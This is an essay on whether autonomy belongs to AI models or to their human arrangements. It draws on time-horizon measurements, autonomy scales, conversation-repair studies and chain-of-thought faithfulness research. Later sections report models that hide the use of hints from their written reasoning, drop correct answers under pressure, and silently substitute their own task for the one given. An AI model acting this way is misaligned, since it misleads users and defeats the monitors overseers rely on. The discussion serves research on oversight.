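Suppose a company gives its coding agent the same hundred tasks every month. One month an engineer replaces the agent's language model but leaves the staff, instructions, tools and checks on the finished work unchanged. The old model completed 40 tasks. The new one completes 70 and recovers from errors that stopped the old one. Since only the model changed, it must account for the difference.

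Proponents of the property view use a counterfactual test to find out whether autonomy belongs to a machine. They hold the people, tools and task fixed, change the model, and look for a change in conduct. They can accept everything Suchman documents about hidden labor and prepared surroundings, because people contribute the same amount with either model.

The engineer could also keep the model and rewrite the instructions, and if the agent then completed 20 more tasks, the improvement would be due to the instructions. Neither experiment shows how much of the total comes from the model, just as no one can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Swapping the model shows only that the model matters, which few relational critics would deny.

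Repeating the swap in different arrangements of harness, prompts and people gives better evidence. If model A is more capable than model B in its own right, A should complete a larger share of tasks in almost every arrangement. For example, A might complete 70 tasks to B's 40 in one harness, and 50 to B's 30 in another. But if B completes 60 to A's 50 in the second harness, neither model is simply better, and success would be a property of the pairing of model and harness, as the relational view holds. Comparing real agents across harnesses can show which pattern they follow.

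A relational critic can also object that the model is itself a human product. People wrote the text it learned from, chose its training tasks and wrote the checks that scored its attempts. The property theorist can answer that where an ability came from doesn't settle who has it now. A violinist, for example, learns her technique from teachers but keeps it when she changes orchestras.

### Definitions of an autonomous agent

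The test needs an account of which conduct counts. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents as systems capable of increasingly complex and consequential goal-directed action in several domains, with limited external control. Their definition does not require a mind like a human's. They note that a robot may cross a room without humanlike beliefs about it.

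Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the power to affect one's surroundings, and it depends on where the agent operates as well as on what it can do. An agent that can take a few limited actions in the physical world gets the same efficacy rating as one that can take much more extensive actions, but only through human intermediaries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore expect the same model to have very different profiles in different environments and with different tools, which already departs somewhat from the idea that everything of interest is inside the model.

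*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes an agent as a point in a space whose seven dimensions are capacities: representing the environment and oneself, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and autonomy, which is the ability to exercise the other six without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both count as agents with low levels of these capacities, while a grain of sand in a current does not count as an agent.

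Chai and Railton's most interesting case is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, which counts against the expectation that a machine gets worse as people withdraw from it. But the developers still supplied the rules, and chess suits this kind of learning unusually well because a program can determine the winner without human help. Chai and Railton acknowledge that people still set most of the goals that current agents pursue.

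Symons and Abumusab (2024) give the least demanding account in *Social Agency for Artifacts*. They reject the search for a threshold that separates agents from everything else. They complain that philosophers take a normal adult as the model and conclude that machines cannot be agents, while technologists deny that human agency is anything special. They ask instead which aspects of agency a system has, and to what degree. By this standard, some chatbots are already social agents, because they respond to social norms and can change relations between people. Their examples include CarynAI, a chatbot version of a Snapchat influencer that sold romantic companionship at a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers in May 2023.

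Symons and Abumusab also distrust common sense about agency, partly because companies have commercial reasons to build products that fool people. They think an observer's impression can be wrong, and that the way to correct it is to examine the system.

Researchers have developed numerical measures of some of these capacities. Lassiter and Bent describe one for agents that have to find their way to a place. Each successful trip scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took, and a failed trip scores 0. An agent that reaches its destination in 20 meters when the shortest route is 10 meters scores 0.5 for that trip. The agent's final score is the average over all trips.

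### Reading autonomy from the code

One can also measure autonomy without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Cihon, Stein and colleagues, proposes inspecting the orchestration code, the part of the harness that determines when to call the model and what to do with its output. An inspector scores the code for impact and oversight. A program that can only draft emails, for instance, would have less impact than one that can send them, and a line of code that makes the agent wait for approval would count as oversight. Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications. Inspection is cheaper than running an agent and observing it, and safer, because a dangerous agent never runs.

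Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give a scale that shows what such an inspector might look for:

| Type of system | What the model determines | What people determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which tools exist |
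| Multi-step agent | What to do next, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Only the request |

They argue that developers should not build the last type, because the risks to people grow as users give up control. They also doubt that AI systems have genuine agency, since nobody has established that these systems have the mental states philosophers usually require for it. One can thus grade a system's autonomy without settling whether it is an agent in the full sense.

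Inspection does badly on the counterfactual test. If an engineer replaces the model but leaves the orchestration code alone, the score will ordinarily stay the same, even if the old model repeated a failing command until it ran out of time and the new one finds a way around the problem. The score measures how much freedom the design gives whatever model runs in it. That freedom is a real property of the whole system, but it also reflects decisions that people made, so Suchman would have little reason to object to it.

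### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement that does respond to a change of model is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as a way to express what AI systems can do in terms of human effort. METR, where most of them worked, estimates it as follows:

1. The staff collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
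2. They pay skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
3. They run the AI agent on each task six times and record how often it succeeds.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

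If p is the chance of success and t is the time a person takes to do the task, the curve has the form log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t. A more capable agent generally has a larger a, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent chance the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the time at which log t = a / b. If an agent has a horizon of two hours at 50 percent and half an hour at 80 percent, it succeeds on 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its 50 percent horizon. Because the curve is symmetrical on this scale, it should succeed on about 20 percent of tasks four times as long as that horizon, or eight hours.

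The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. On tasks of roughly two hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

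Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives a doubling time of four months on METR's plot and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over 20 months, a time horizon would grow 32-fold at the faster rate and about sevenfold at the slower one.

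These figures are the best evidence for the property view. METR has in effect run the counterfactual test dozens of times by trying successive models on similar tasks, and the newer models complete far more of them. No one helps an agent during a run, so the gains cannot come from human intervention at that stage.

METR's measurements differ in more than the model being tested. For each model, its staff choose a suitable scaffold using a small set of practice tasks and adjust it to remove spurious failures. This is a fair way to compare what models can do at their best, but it compares pairs of models and scaffolds. The November update also added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, which METR had warned was unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. The longest horizons from 2025 and late 2026 therefore come from somewhat different tests.

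The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and that many of the human times for long tasks were guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that an error as large as the typical difference between two skilled people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

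Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

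A larger problem for the property view is that the horizon depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a person has already turned a problem into an assignment. METR compares the agent to a new hire, who lacks the background an experienced colleague has. It also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to statistics alone.

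Models show the same limit in work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A system can have a property that varies with conditions. A car has a fuel economy even though it burns more in city traffic than on a test track, and buyers can use the official figures to compare cars as long as the cars rank in roughly the same order on real roads. The time horizon supports treating autonomy as a property in this qualified sense. It measures how difficult a task an agent can finish without help, for a certain kind of task. It does not measure whether the agent chooses its own goals or can answer for the result.

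### The enactive denial

Someone can hold that autonomy is a property and deny that any language model has it. In cognitive science, enactive theorists hold that thinking grows out of a living body's efforts to keep itself going, and they define autonomy accordingly. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, restate the case that Barandiaran and Almendros made against language models in 2025. It rests on three conditions, which a bacterium swimming toward sugar illustrates:

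- Individuality: the system sets itself apart from its surroundings and maintains itself. The bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane.
- Normativity: the system has norms of its own, so things can go well or badly for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it would die without food.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and regulates them. The bacterium swims, whereas a speck of dust only drifts.

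According to Cuffari and colleagues, language models exist and keep running only because people intervene. The models' norms come from the loss function, a formula that scores errors during training and is external to the model's own operation. A conversation with a chatbot also begins only when a person prompts it. Cuffari and colleagues conclude that purposes structure a model's output, but that the model has none of its own.

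The last condition is the easiest for engineers to weaken. They can set an agent to run on a schedule or respond to incoming messages, so nobody has to prompt it each time, though somebody did write the schedule. The argument about norms is harder to answer. One might object that human norms also come from outside, through evolution and upbringing. An enactive theorist can reply that hunger became the animal's own concern because an animal that ignores it dies, whereas nothing happens to a language model when its answer is wrong.

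METR's chart does not measure this kind of autonomy. A model with a ten-year time horizon would still fail the three conditions if people kept it running and supplied its norms. The enactive definition is therefore useful for asking whether a machine has interests of its own, but of little use for predicting which of two coding agents will fix a website. Chai and Railton, who want to explain behavior, count the robot vacuum cleaner as an agent.

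### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also treat autonomy as a property of the system, but they define it as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* keeps the model, tools and computer the same and varies only the user's role, to show that capability alone does not determine how autonomous an agent is. In its example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it, and can take over at any time. When the user is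 a consultant, the agent leads and asks about preferences, and the user can comment or pause the work but may have no way to take control. In the two remaining roles, the user's part shrinks to approving actions and then to observing them.

This reverses the counterfactual test, because the model stays the same while the agent's autonomy changes. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

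Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy agrees with much of the relational critique. An agent that consults its user is less autonomous than the same agent left alone, so autonomy depends on how the two divide the work. Autonomy is still a property of the system in that developers build this division into the product, where an outside body could check it before anyone uses the agent. Feng and colleagues propose that such bodies issue "autonomy certificates." Suchman's test for weapons is similar, because it depends on whether the design requires human control.

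Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, also defines each level by what remains for the principal, the person or group the agent serves. At the lowest level, the system can act only as the principal dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions, and at the top it performs all tasks without oversight. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) treats agency as how a system organizes its behavior over time, which observers infer from what it does. But he goes further on autonomy, calling an agent autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization to act on their behalf. By this rule, a coding agent that works for a developer is not autonomous, however capable it is.

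The property view is thus easier to defend for capability than for autonomy. Its defenders can reply that capability limits the roles a sensible user will take. Few people would merely observe an agent that fails at six tasks out of ten, so as models improve, users can reasonably supervise them less closely. Finding out how far they actually do so requires studying how people use the systems.

### Where the views make different predictions

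The property and relational views agree about much of what happens when an agent works well. They come apart where a capacity would have to travel without the people and surroundings that usually support it:

| Point of difference | If autonomy belongs mainly to the system | If it belongs mainly to the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual understanding | Better models notice and repair misunderstandings with many kinds of user | Conversations work because users do most of the repair, and fail when they stop |
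| Scaffolding | A better model keeps its lead when the harness changes | Changing the harness matters as much as changing the model, and can reverse the order |
| Latitude in use | People leave agents alone for longer as models improve | Latitude depends on stakes, rules and habits, and varies widely for the same model |
| Specification gaming | A tendency to satisfy the score while defeating its purpose follows a model from task to task | The tendency comes from the way people wrote the task, and disappears when they rewrite it |
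| Conduct outside prepared settings | Competence declines gradually as conditions become less familiar | Competence drops sharply once nobody has prepared the setting |

The attribution view makes predictions about observers. If it is right, observers can assign different shares of credit and blame to two agents that behave identically on all five points.

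## Whether language models and people can make sense of each other

If the property view is right, better models should notice and repair misunderstandings with many kinds of user, whereas on the relational view users should still do most of the repair. The photocopier's help system could not fairly test either view, because it could ask only the questions its designer had written in advance and could not hear what its users said. Language models can ask about whatever is unclear and take in an answer in ordinary words.

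In the 1986 talk, Suchman described machines as "resource-limited participants" in an interaction, and traced their troubles to a "fundamental asymmetry" between what people and machines can draw on to make sense of a situation. The asymmetry has four parts, and engineers have reduced some far more than others. A machine may have poor access to the situation, or no way to notice and repair trouble. It may lack the background that people take for granted in each other. It may also not be answerable for what it says, as a person is when others ask them to justify a remark or take it back.

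### The garden path with a present-day agent

What an agent can detect depends on what its harness connects it to. A coding agent can read a project's files and error logs, and other agents work from images of a screen or from a camera. In the garden path case, two users wanted four copies of a three-page document and put only the first page in the feeder. Suppose the copier had an agent connected to a microphone, a camera, and the machine's sensors and manual.

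| What the users did | What the help system detected | What an agent could detect | What the agent would have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded one page | Paper in the feeder | Two more pages on the table | Whether those pages belong to the job |
| Asked, "So it made four of the first?" | Nothing | "The first" implies that there are others | Whether anyone wants an answer from the machine |
| Put in page two and asked, "Does it say to put it in yet?" | Paper in a feeder that should be empty | They expect an instruction that will never come | Whether four copies of each page in turn would suit them |
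| Read "Remove the original" and replied that they had "moved" it | Paper still in the feeder | They took "remove" to mean making room for the next page | Whether to explain the feeder or let them finish their way |

A current language model with the manual could infer the mistake from the question about the first page and tell the users to load all three pages together.

Hearing the users would not solve every problem on the tapes. One user, trying to work out which part was the document cover, looked at the diagram and told her partner "that's this". Only a camera could show that "this" was the whole hinged top of the machine. When they closed it, the help system displayed an earlier instruction again in the same words. Suchman points out that people usually rephrase a directive rather than repeat it word for word, unless the listener failed to hear it. A language model can also rephrase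 an instruction.

The agent would still have trouble knowing when to speak. The users were talking to each other, and an agent that answered every remark would soon be a nuisance, whereas a colleague at the next desk could tell at a glance whether they wanted help. Someone working alone might load only one page and say nothing. Suchman infers that the users skipped the instruction to load every page because they thought they already knew what to do, so they might have ignored an agent for the same reason.

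An agent could also have all this evidence and still carry on with the wrong job. Researchers have tested this, though in text conversations rather than with copiers.

### Who repairs the conversation

People frequently repair their conversations. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Murrinh-Patha, a language of northern Australia. In 48.5 hours of talk, listeners signaled a problem for the speaker to fix 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. Every language had the same three kinds of signal. A listener can leave the problem unspecified ("Huh?"), ask about one part of it ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). People tended to choose the most specific kind they could,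 which saves the speaker work. On average, the signal and the fix together took no longer than the remark they repaired.

A chatbot makes the same move when it asks what a user meant. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for such questions in logs of conversations with OpenAI's models, some from ChatGPT and some from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Grounding is the process by which people establish that they understand each other. The researchers compared these logs with dialogues in which a person played the assistant. A language model labeled each turn, and its labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well.

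| Share of turns | Conversations with a model | Conversations with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects the assistant or restates a request | about 23% | about 7% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that models clarify a third as often as their users do. But the human assistants clarified no more often than the models, so the low rate alone doesn't show a failure. Better evidence of failure is how often users had to correct the models. Also, about 11 percent of the ChatGPT sessions were new attempts at something the user had tried in the previous half hour. The chance that a user would have to correct the model or start over rose from 12 percent to 30 percent if they had just done so. Some of the difference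 between the models and the human assistants may come from the tasks, because people brought narrower requests to the human assistants than the public brings to a chatbot.

These rates are per turn, while those of Dingemanse and colleagues are per minute, so the two cannot be compared directly. But repair began later in the chat logs than it does among friends. A confused friend speaks up before going on, whereas the model usually went ahead and the user started the repair after seeing the result.

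Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared how language models perform when they receive an instruction all at once and when they receive it in pieces. They split up instructions from existing tests. One is a math problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task, 15 models averaged about 90 percent with the whole instruction and 65 percent with the pieces. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions,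 and then rely on their own wrong answers when the missing facts arrived.

The simulated user always stayed on topic and eventually supplied every fact, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse. But a real user might object to a bad early answer more pointedly than the simulated one did.

Two follow-ups disagree about the remedy. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, and argues that larger models will not close it. The claim, as Bensen (2026) explains in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, is that models assume an ambiguous request means what most people would mean by it, and that larger models do so more strongly. The copier's designer had a similar problem because he had to write instructions "for any user who might come along". The proposed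 solution is for a second model to rewrite each ambiguous message as an explicit instruction.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, gave one copy of a model the complete instruction and another the same instruction in pieces, and trained the second to respond as the first did. When instructions came in pieces, small models from four families then reached 92 to 100 percent of their performance with complete instructions. This is good evidence for the property view, because the conversations stayed the same and a change in the model removed most of the trouble. It also shows that developers can change more than a model's size.

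Both follow-ups share a limitation with the original experiment, though. In each conversation, the user has a complete instruction but hasn't finished giving it, whereas people often don't have a complete instruction to give. Suchman observed that in conversation "our own intentions are clarified for us by the response of the other", and a test with a fixed answer cannot measure whether a model helps people clarify their intentions.

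### What happens when a user objects

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that a main aim of his program ELIZA was to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a program people could really converse with would have to reveal its misunderstandings. Suchman took this to be the crucial limit on talk with machines. A language model can now reply that it doesn't understand what a user means, but it may not do so at the right time.

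In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026), Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß gave five models 5,111 math problems, 2,600 of which had no answer. In one of these, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows with minus six crayons in each row, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated that she had minus 96 crayons. The researchers then questioned each answer once, by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether that particular answer was correct, or suggesting a wrong one ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). The conversation ended with the model's reply.

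| Model | Unsolvable problems it recognized at first | Right answers it kept when questioned (solvable problems) | Wrong answers it corrected when questioned (solvable problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% | roughly 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97–100% | roughly 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

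A good partner would treat "Are you sure?" as a reason to check, and would change only the wrong answers. None of the models did this reliably. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept almost all their answers, right or wrong. The DeepSeek model fixed most of its mistakes but also abandoned at least three in ten of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the solvable problems, although it made so few mistakes there that its correction rate is based on about 50 problems. On the unsolvable problems, it adopted the suggestion of 36 in 1,127 of 2,600 cases.

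The models sometimes detected that something was wrong. When Claude gave a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem, its reply mentioned the difficulty about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent for Phi-4. These figures are approximate because they come from a simple classifier with 75 percent accuracy. In those cases, a reader could have caught the problem from the full reply but not from the final number alone.

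The experiment covers one kind of task, and developers have since released stronger models than the five it tested. Its most useful finding may be that the models failed in opposite ways. A user who has learned to press one model until it reconsiders will talk another out of a correct answer.

Conversation analysts have asked similar questions about real exchanges. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) aimed to classify how voice assistants process the expressions people use to start a repair. Lachenmaier and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of ChatGPT by Ole Pütz and Elena Esposito, who argued that when a user corrects a misunderstanding, the model does not reinterpret the earlier remark as a person would.

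Bensen describes a modern garden path from a frustrating coding session. Bensen told a model that the project would return to a certain framework in the future and "unify it", but that today it had to escape from a loop. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today", and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". It had turned a commitment to unify the framework later into a decision never to do so. Bensen got what looked like confirmation, as the copier's users did when the screen showed that the copies had been made. Nothing in the reply invited a repair, and any later work would have built on the altered plan.

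Bensen then showed the exchange to models from 10 families, and none identified the reversal without help. The result is striking, but the evidence is thin. It rests on a single exchange from Bensen's own work, and Bensen alone judged the answers and revised the questions along the way. The study does identify a kind of misunderstanding that the larger experiments would miss, because they count wrong answers and this misunderstanding looked like agreement.

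Users may let more of these misunderstandings pass than they would with a person. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a 2016 finding by Corti and Gillespie that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. This seems to conflict with the chat logs, in which users often corrected models. Both could be true if models caused so many more misunderstandings that users made more corrections in total while overlooking a larger share of the misunderstandings. The logs cannot settle this, because unnoticed misunderstandings leave no corrections to count.

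Abbaschian worries most about chains of agents. In an invented example, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defense ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant guesses, the ministry's own assistant summarizes the letter as an order, and the minister takes the lack of hedging as a sign of urgency. Two people in a room would probably have caught each of these ordinary misunderstandings.

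### Shared background and answerability

Garfinkel's students could not list everything they took for granted in a conversation. Language models don't need such a list, because they learn from text written by people who relied on this background.

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, analyze the journalist Kevin Roose's 2023 conversation with Sydney, the internal name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose asked for the chatbot's code name, it declined, apologized and gave a reason, as a polite English speaker would to soften a refusal. Roose repeatedly ignored its questions about himself. Jones and colleagues attribute the chatbot's manners to what the anthropologist Dell Hymes called communicative competence, the ability to speak in a way that suits the culture and the occasion. They consider this a dramatic difference from earlier, rule-based programs,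 and their claim doesn't require Sydney to have had feelings.

One transcript can show that such competence is possible, but not how often it fails. The answer that Faye has minus six crayons is a useful counterexample, because everyone knows that nobody can own fewer than zero crayons, and any of the five models could probably have said so if asked. The model had this background knowledge available, but it was answering a math problem, which calls for a number. An agent can also know a lot about offices without knowing that the people in a particular office always staple their reports. It has to learn such things by reading files or memory notes, or by asking.

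Answerability is different because more knowledge may not help at all. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that people decide whether a model's output is correct and are accountable for it, and that the output has no practical standing until people take it up. Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which speakers keep track of what each has committed to and is entitled to say. To make a commitment, a speaker must be open to challenge and bear the consequences of being wrong. On Fenoglio's account, a model's output can enter this practice, but the model never holds a position in it, however capable it becomes.

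One objection is that models may be able to report on themselves. The researcher Jack Lindsey tested this by inserting representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports about its own state changed. He found a limited and unreliable form of introspection. Fenoglio accepts the result but replies that an accurate report about oneself is still not a commitment, just as a fuel gauge can be accurate without vouching for its reading.

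This argument is persuasive about consequences, since a chatbot loses nothing when it breaks its word. But no behavior could ever count against the argument, as Fenoglio intends, so it gives no way to distinguish a model that defends its answers well from one that doesn't. People are also answerable in a smaller way in ordinary talk, when they stand by or withdraw a remark for good reasons. Models can do this better or worse, and asking "Are you sure?" is a fair way to measure how well.

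Another of Bensen's examples concerns this smaller kind. A user who was writing a document with a model asked whether "we" had been sneaking a different section into the methodology. The model agreed that "you've been sneaking" theory into it. Although they had written the document together, the model's change of pronoun put the blame on the user alone.

### What users can find out about the agent

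The copier's users could see more than the machine could detect, but a language-model agent often sees more than its user does. An agent can read hundreds of files that its user will never open, take many steps in a few minutes, and return a short report. The enzyme search left transcripts of the agents' work, but these must have contained far more text than the human researchers could read closely.

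Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, seems like the natural place to find out what an agent is doing, but users often can't read all of it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes that companies with closed models hide the raw text. Using an indirect method to get GPT-6 Astra to write down its reasoning, it finds that the model wrote out only the crucial steps and resolved the elementary ones internally. This is efficient, but it leaves people less to check.

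The reasoning a model writes may not match the process that produced its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects that process. One common test adds a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is right. If the model follows the hint, its reasoning should mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind, in which models frequently used the hint without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that a model may keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. However, other researchers found that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

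Faithfulness therefore depends on the task as well as the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from experiments in which researchers cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them, or paraphrased them to see whether the answer changed. It also describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although that study used only one kind of hint. Even models that appear faithful can be hard to monitor if their reasoning leaves out an important factor.

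*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows that different reasoning can lie behind the same failure. It tested whether models would stay faithful to a given source, and classified their written reasoning when dealing with what it calls opposing sources. In about 65 percent of cases, and about 97 percent on safety and social topics, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o typically failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the content. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful in about 81 percent of cases.

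Claude's reasoning may well have contained the real reason for what the model did, but it was a reason for doing a different task. Someone who read the reasoning without the original instruction would find it responsible and could not tell that the model had replaced the task.

Users also have little published evidence for comparing models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, using different methods, and Google DeepMind does not include them systematically in its safety framework reports. Outsiders can do some of this testing, and one group has tested 18 frontier models.

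*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a model's written reasoning as "a social object", shaped by what counts as an acceptable explanation, because developers train models to give reasons that people find good and safe. Ethnomethodologists would find this idea familiar. Like a plan in Suchman's account, a chain of thought can guide the work or merely justify it afterward, and a reader often can't tell which from the text. People's explanations of themselves have the same weakness, but a colleague's explanation is seldom the only evidence, since others can usually see some of the work and know how the person has behaved before.

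### Whether the asymmetry is closing or has moved

The argument that the asymmetry is closing rests on improvements to the machine. Developers can give an agent a microphone, a camera and a record of what has happened so far. Chen and colleagues showed that training can recover most of the performance models lose when instructions arrive piecemeal. The evidence of failure also comes largely from older models, so the rates in those chat logs may not hold for the agents people use now.

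The difficulty of seeing what the other party is doing may have moved from the machine to the user. Suchman said that the copier saw its user "through a key-hole". As an agent does more between messages, its user sees a smaller share of what it does, so the chance to repair a misunderstanding depends on what the agent reports.

This is less serious when the user can easily check the result. Someone who asks for a program and has good tests for it may never need to read the agent's reasoning, just as patients rely on surgeons whose thinking they could not follow. When the result is hard to check, as with a long document or a plan for months of work, a mistaken step that the agent has described as agreed may go unnoticed until it causes damage. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can get better at understanding its user while the user gets worse at understanding the agent.

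Researchers could test both at once by planting the same misunderstanding in long jobs done with older and newer models, then recording whether the user or the agent notices it first and how much work depends on it by then. If newer agents catch it early with many kinds of user, the asymmetry is shrinking on the machine's side. If they miss it and only users who reread the whole transcript find it, better access has not been enough. The result would be hardest to interpret if the agent's reasoning mentioned the problem but its report left it out, and the user never read the reasoning.

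## How much of an agent's success is human scaffolding

Swapping harnesses can test the property view against the relational one, since on the property view a better model should keep its lead in any reasonable harness. But people contribute more than the harness, including work they do years before an agent starts and work they do after it finishes.

### The layers of human work

| Layer | What people do | How to measure its effect |
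|---|---|---|
| Training | Write the text a model learns from, supply example answers, build practice tasks and the graders that score them | Train the same model with and without the examples or tasks |
| Harness | Write the loop, tools, memory and permissions | Run one model in several harnesses |
| Task | Choose the problem and word the request | Vary the wording, and record the problems people tried and dropped |
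| Feedback | Write tests that show the agent when it is wrong | Weaken or remove the tests and run the agent again |
| Selection and checking | Decide which outputs to keep and confirm that they are right | Count the outputs behind each published result and the hours people spent checking |

Usually only developers can measure the training layer, because that requires training a model more than once. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did something close to this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained models on sample answers written by about 40 contractors and on the contractors' rankings of model outputs. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but none of this training.

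For today's agents, more of the labor goes into inventing practice tasks and writing graders. Outsiders can have trouble separating this labor from the rest. Anthropic describes its biology group, which ran the enzyme search, as a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory.

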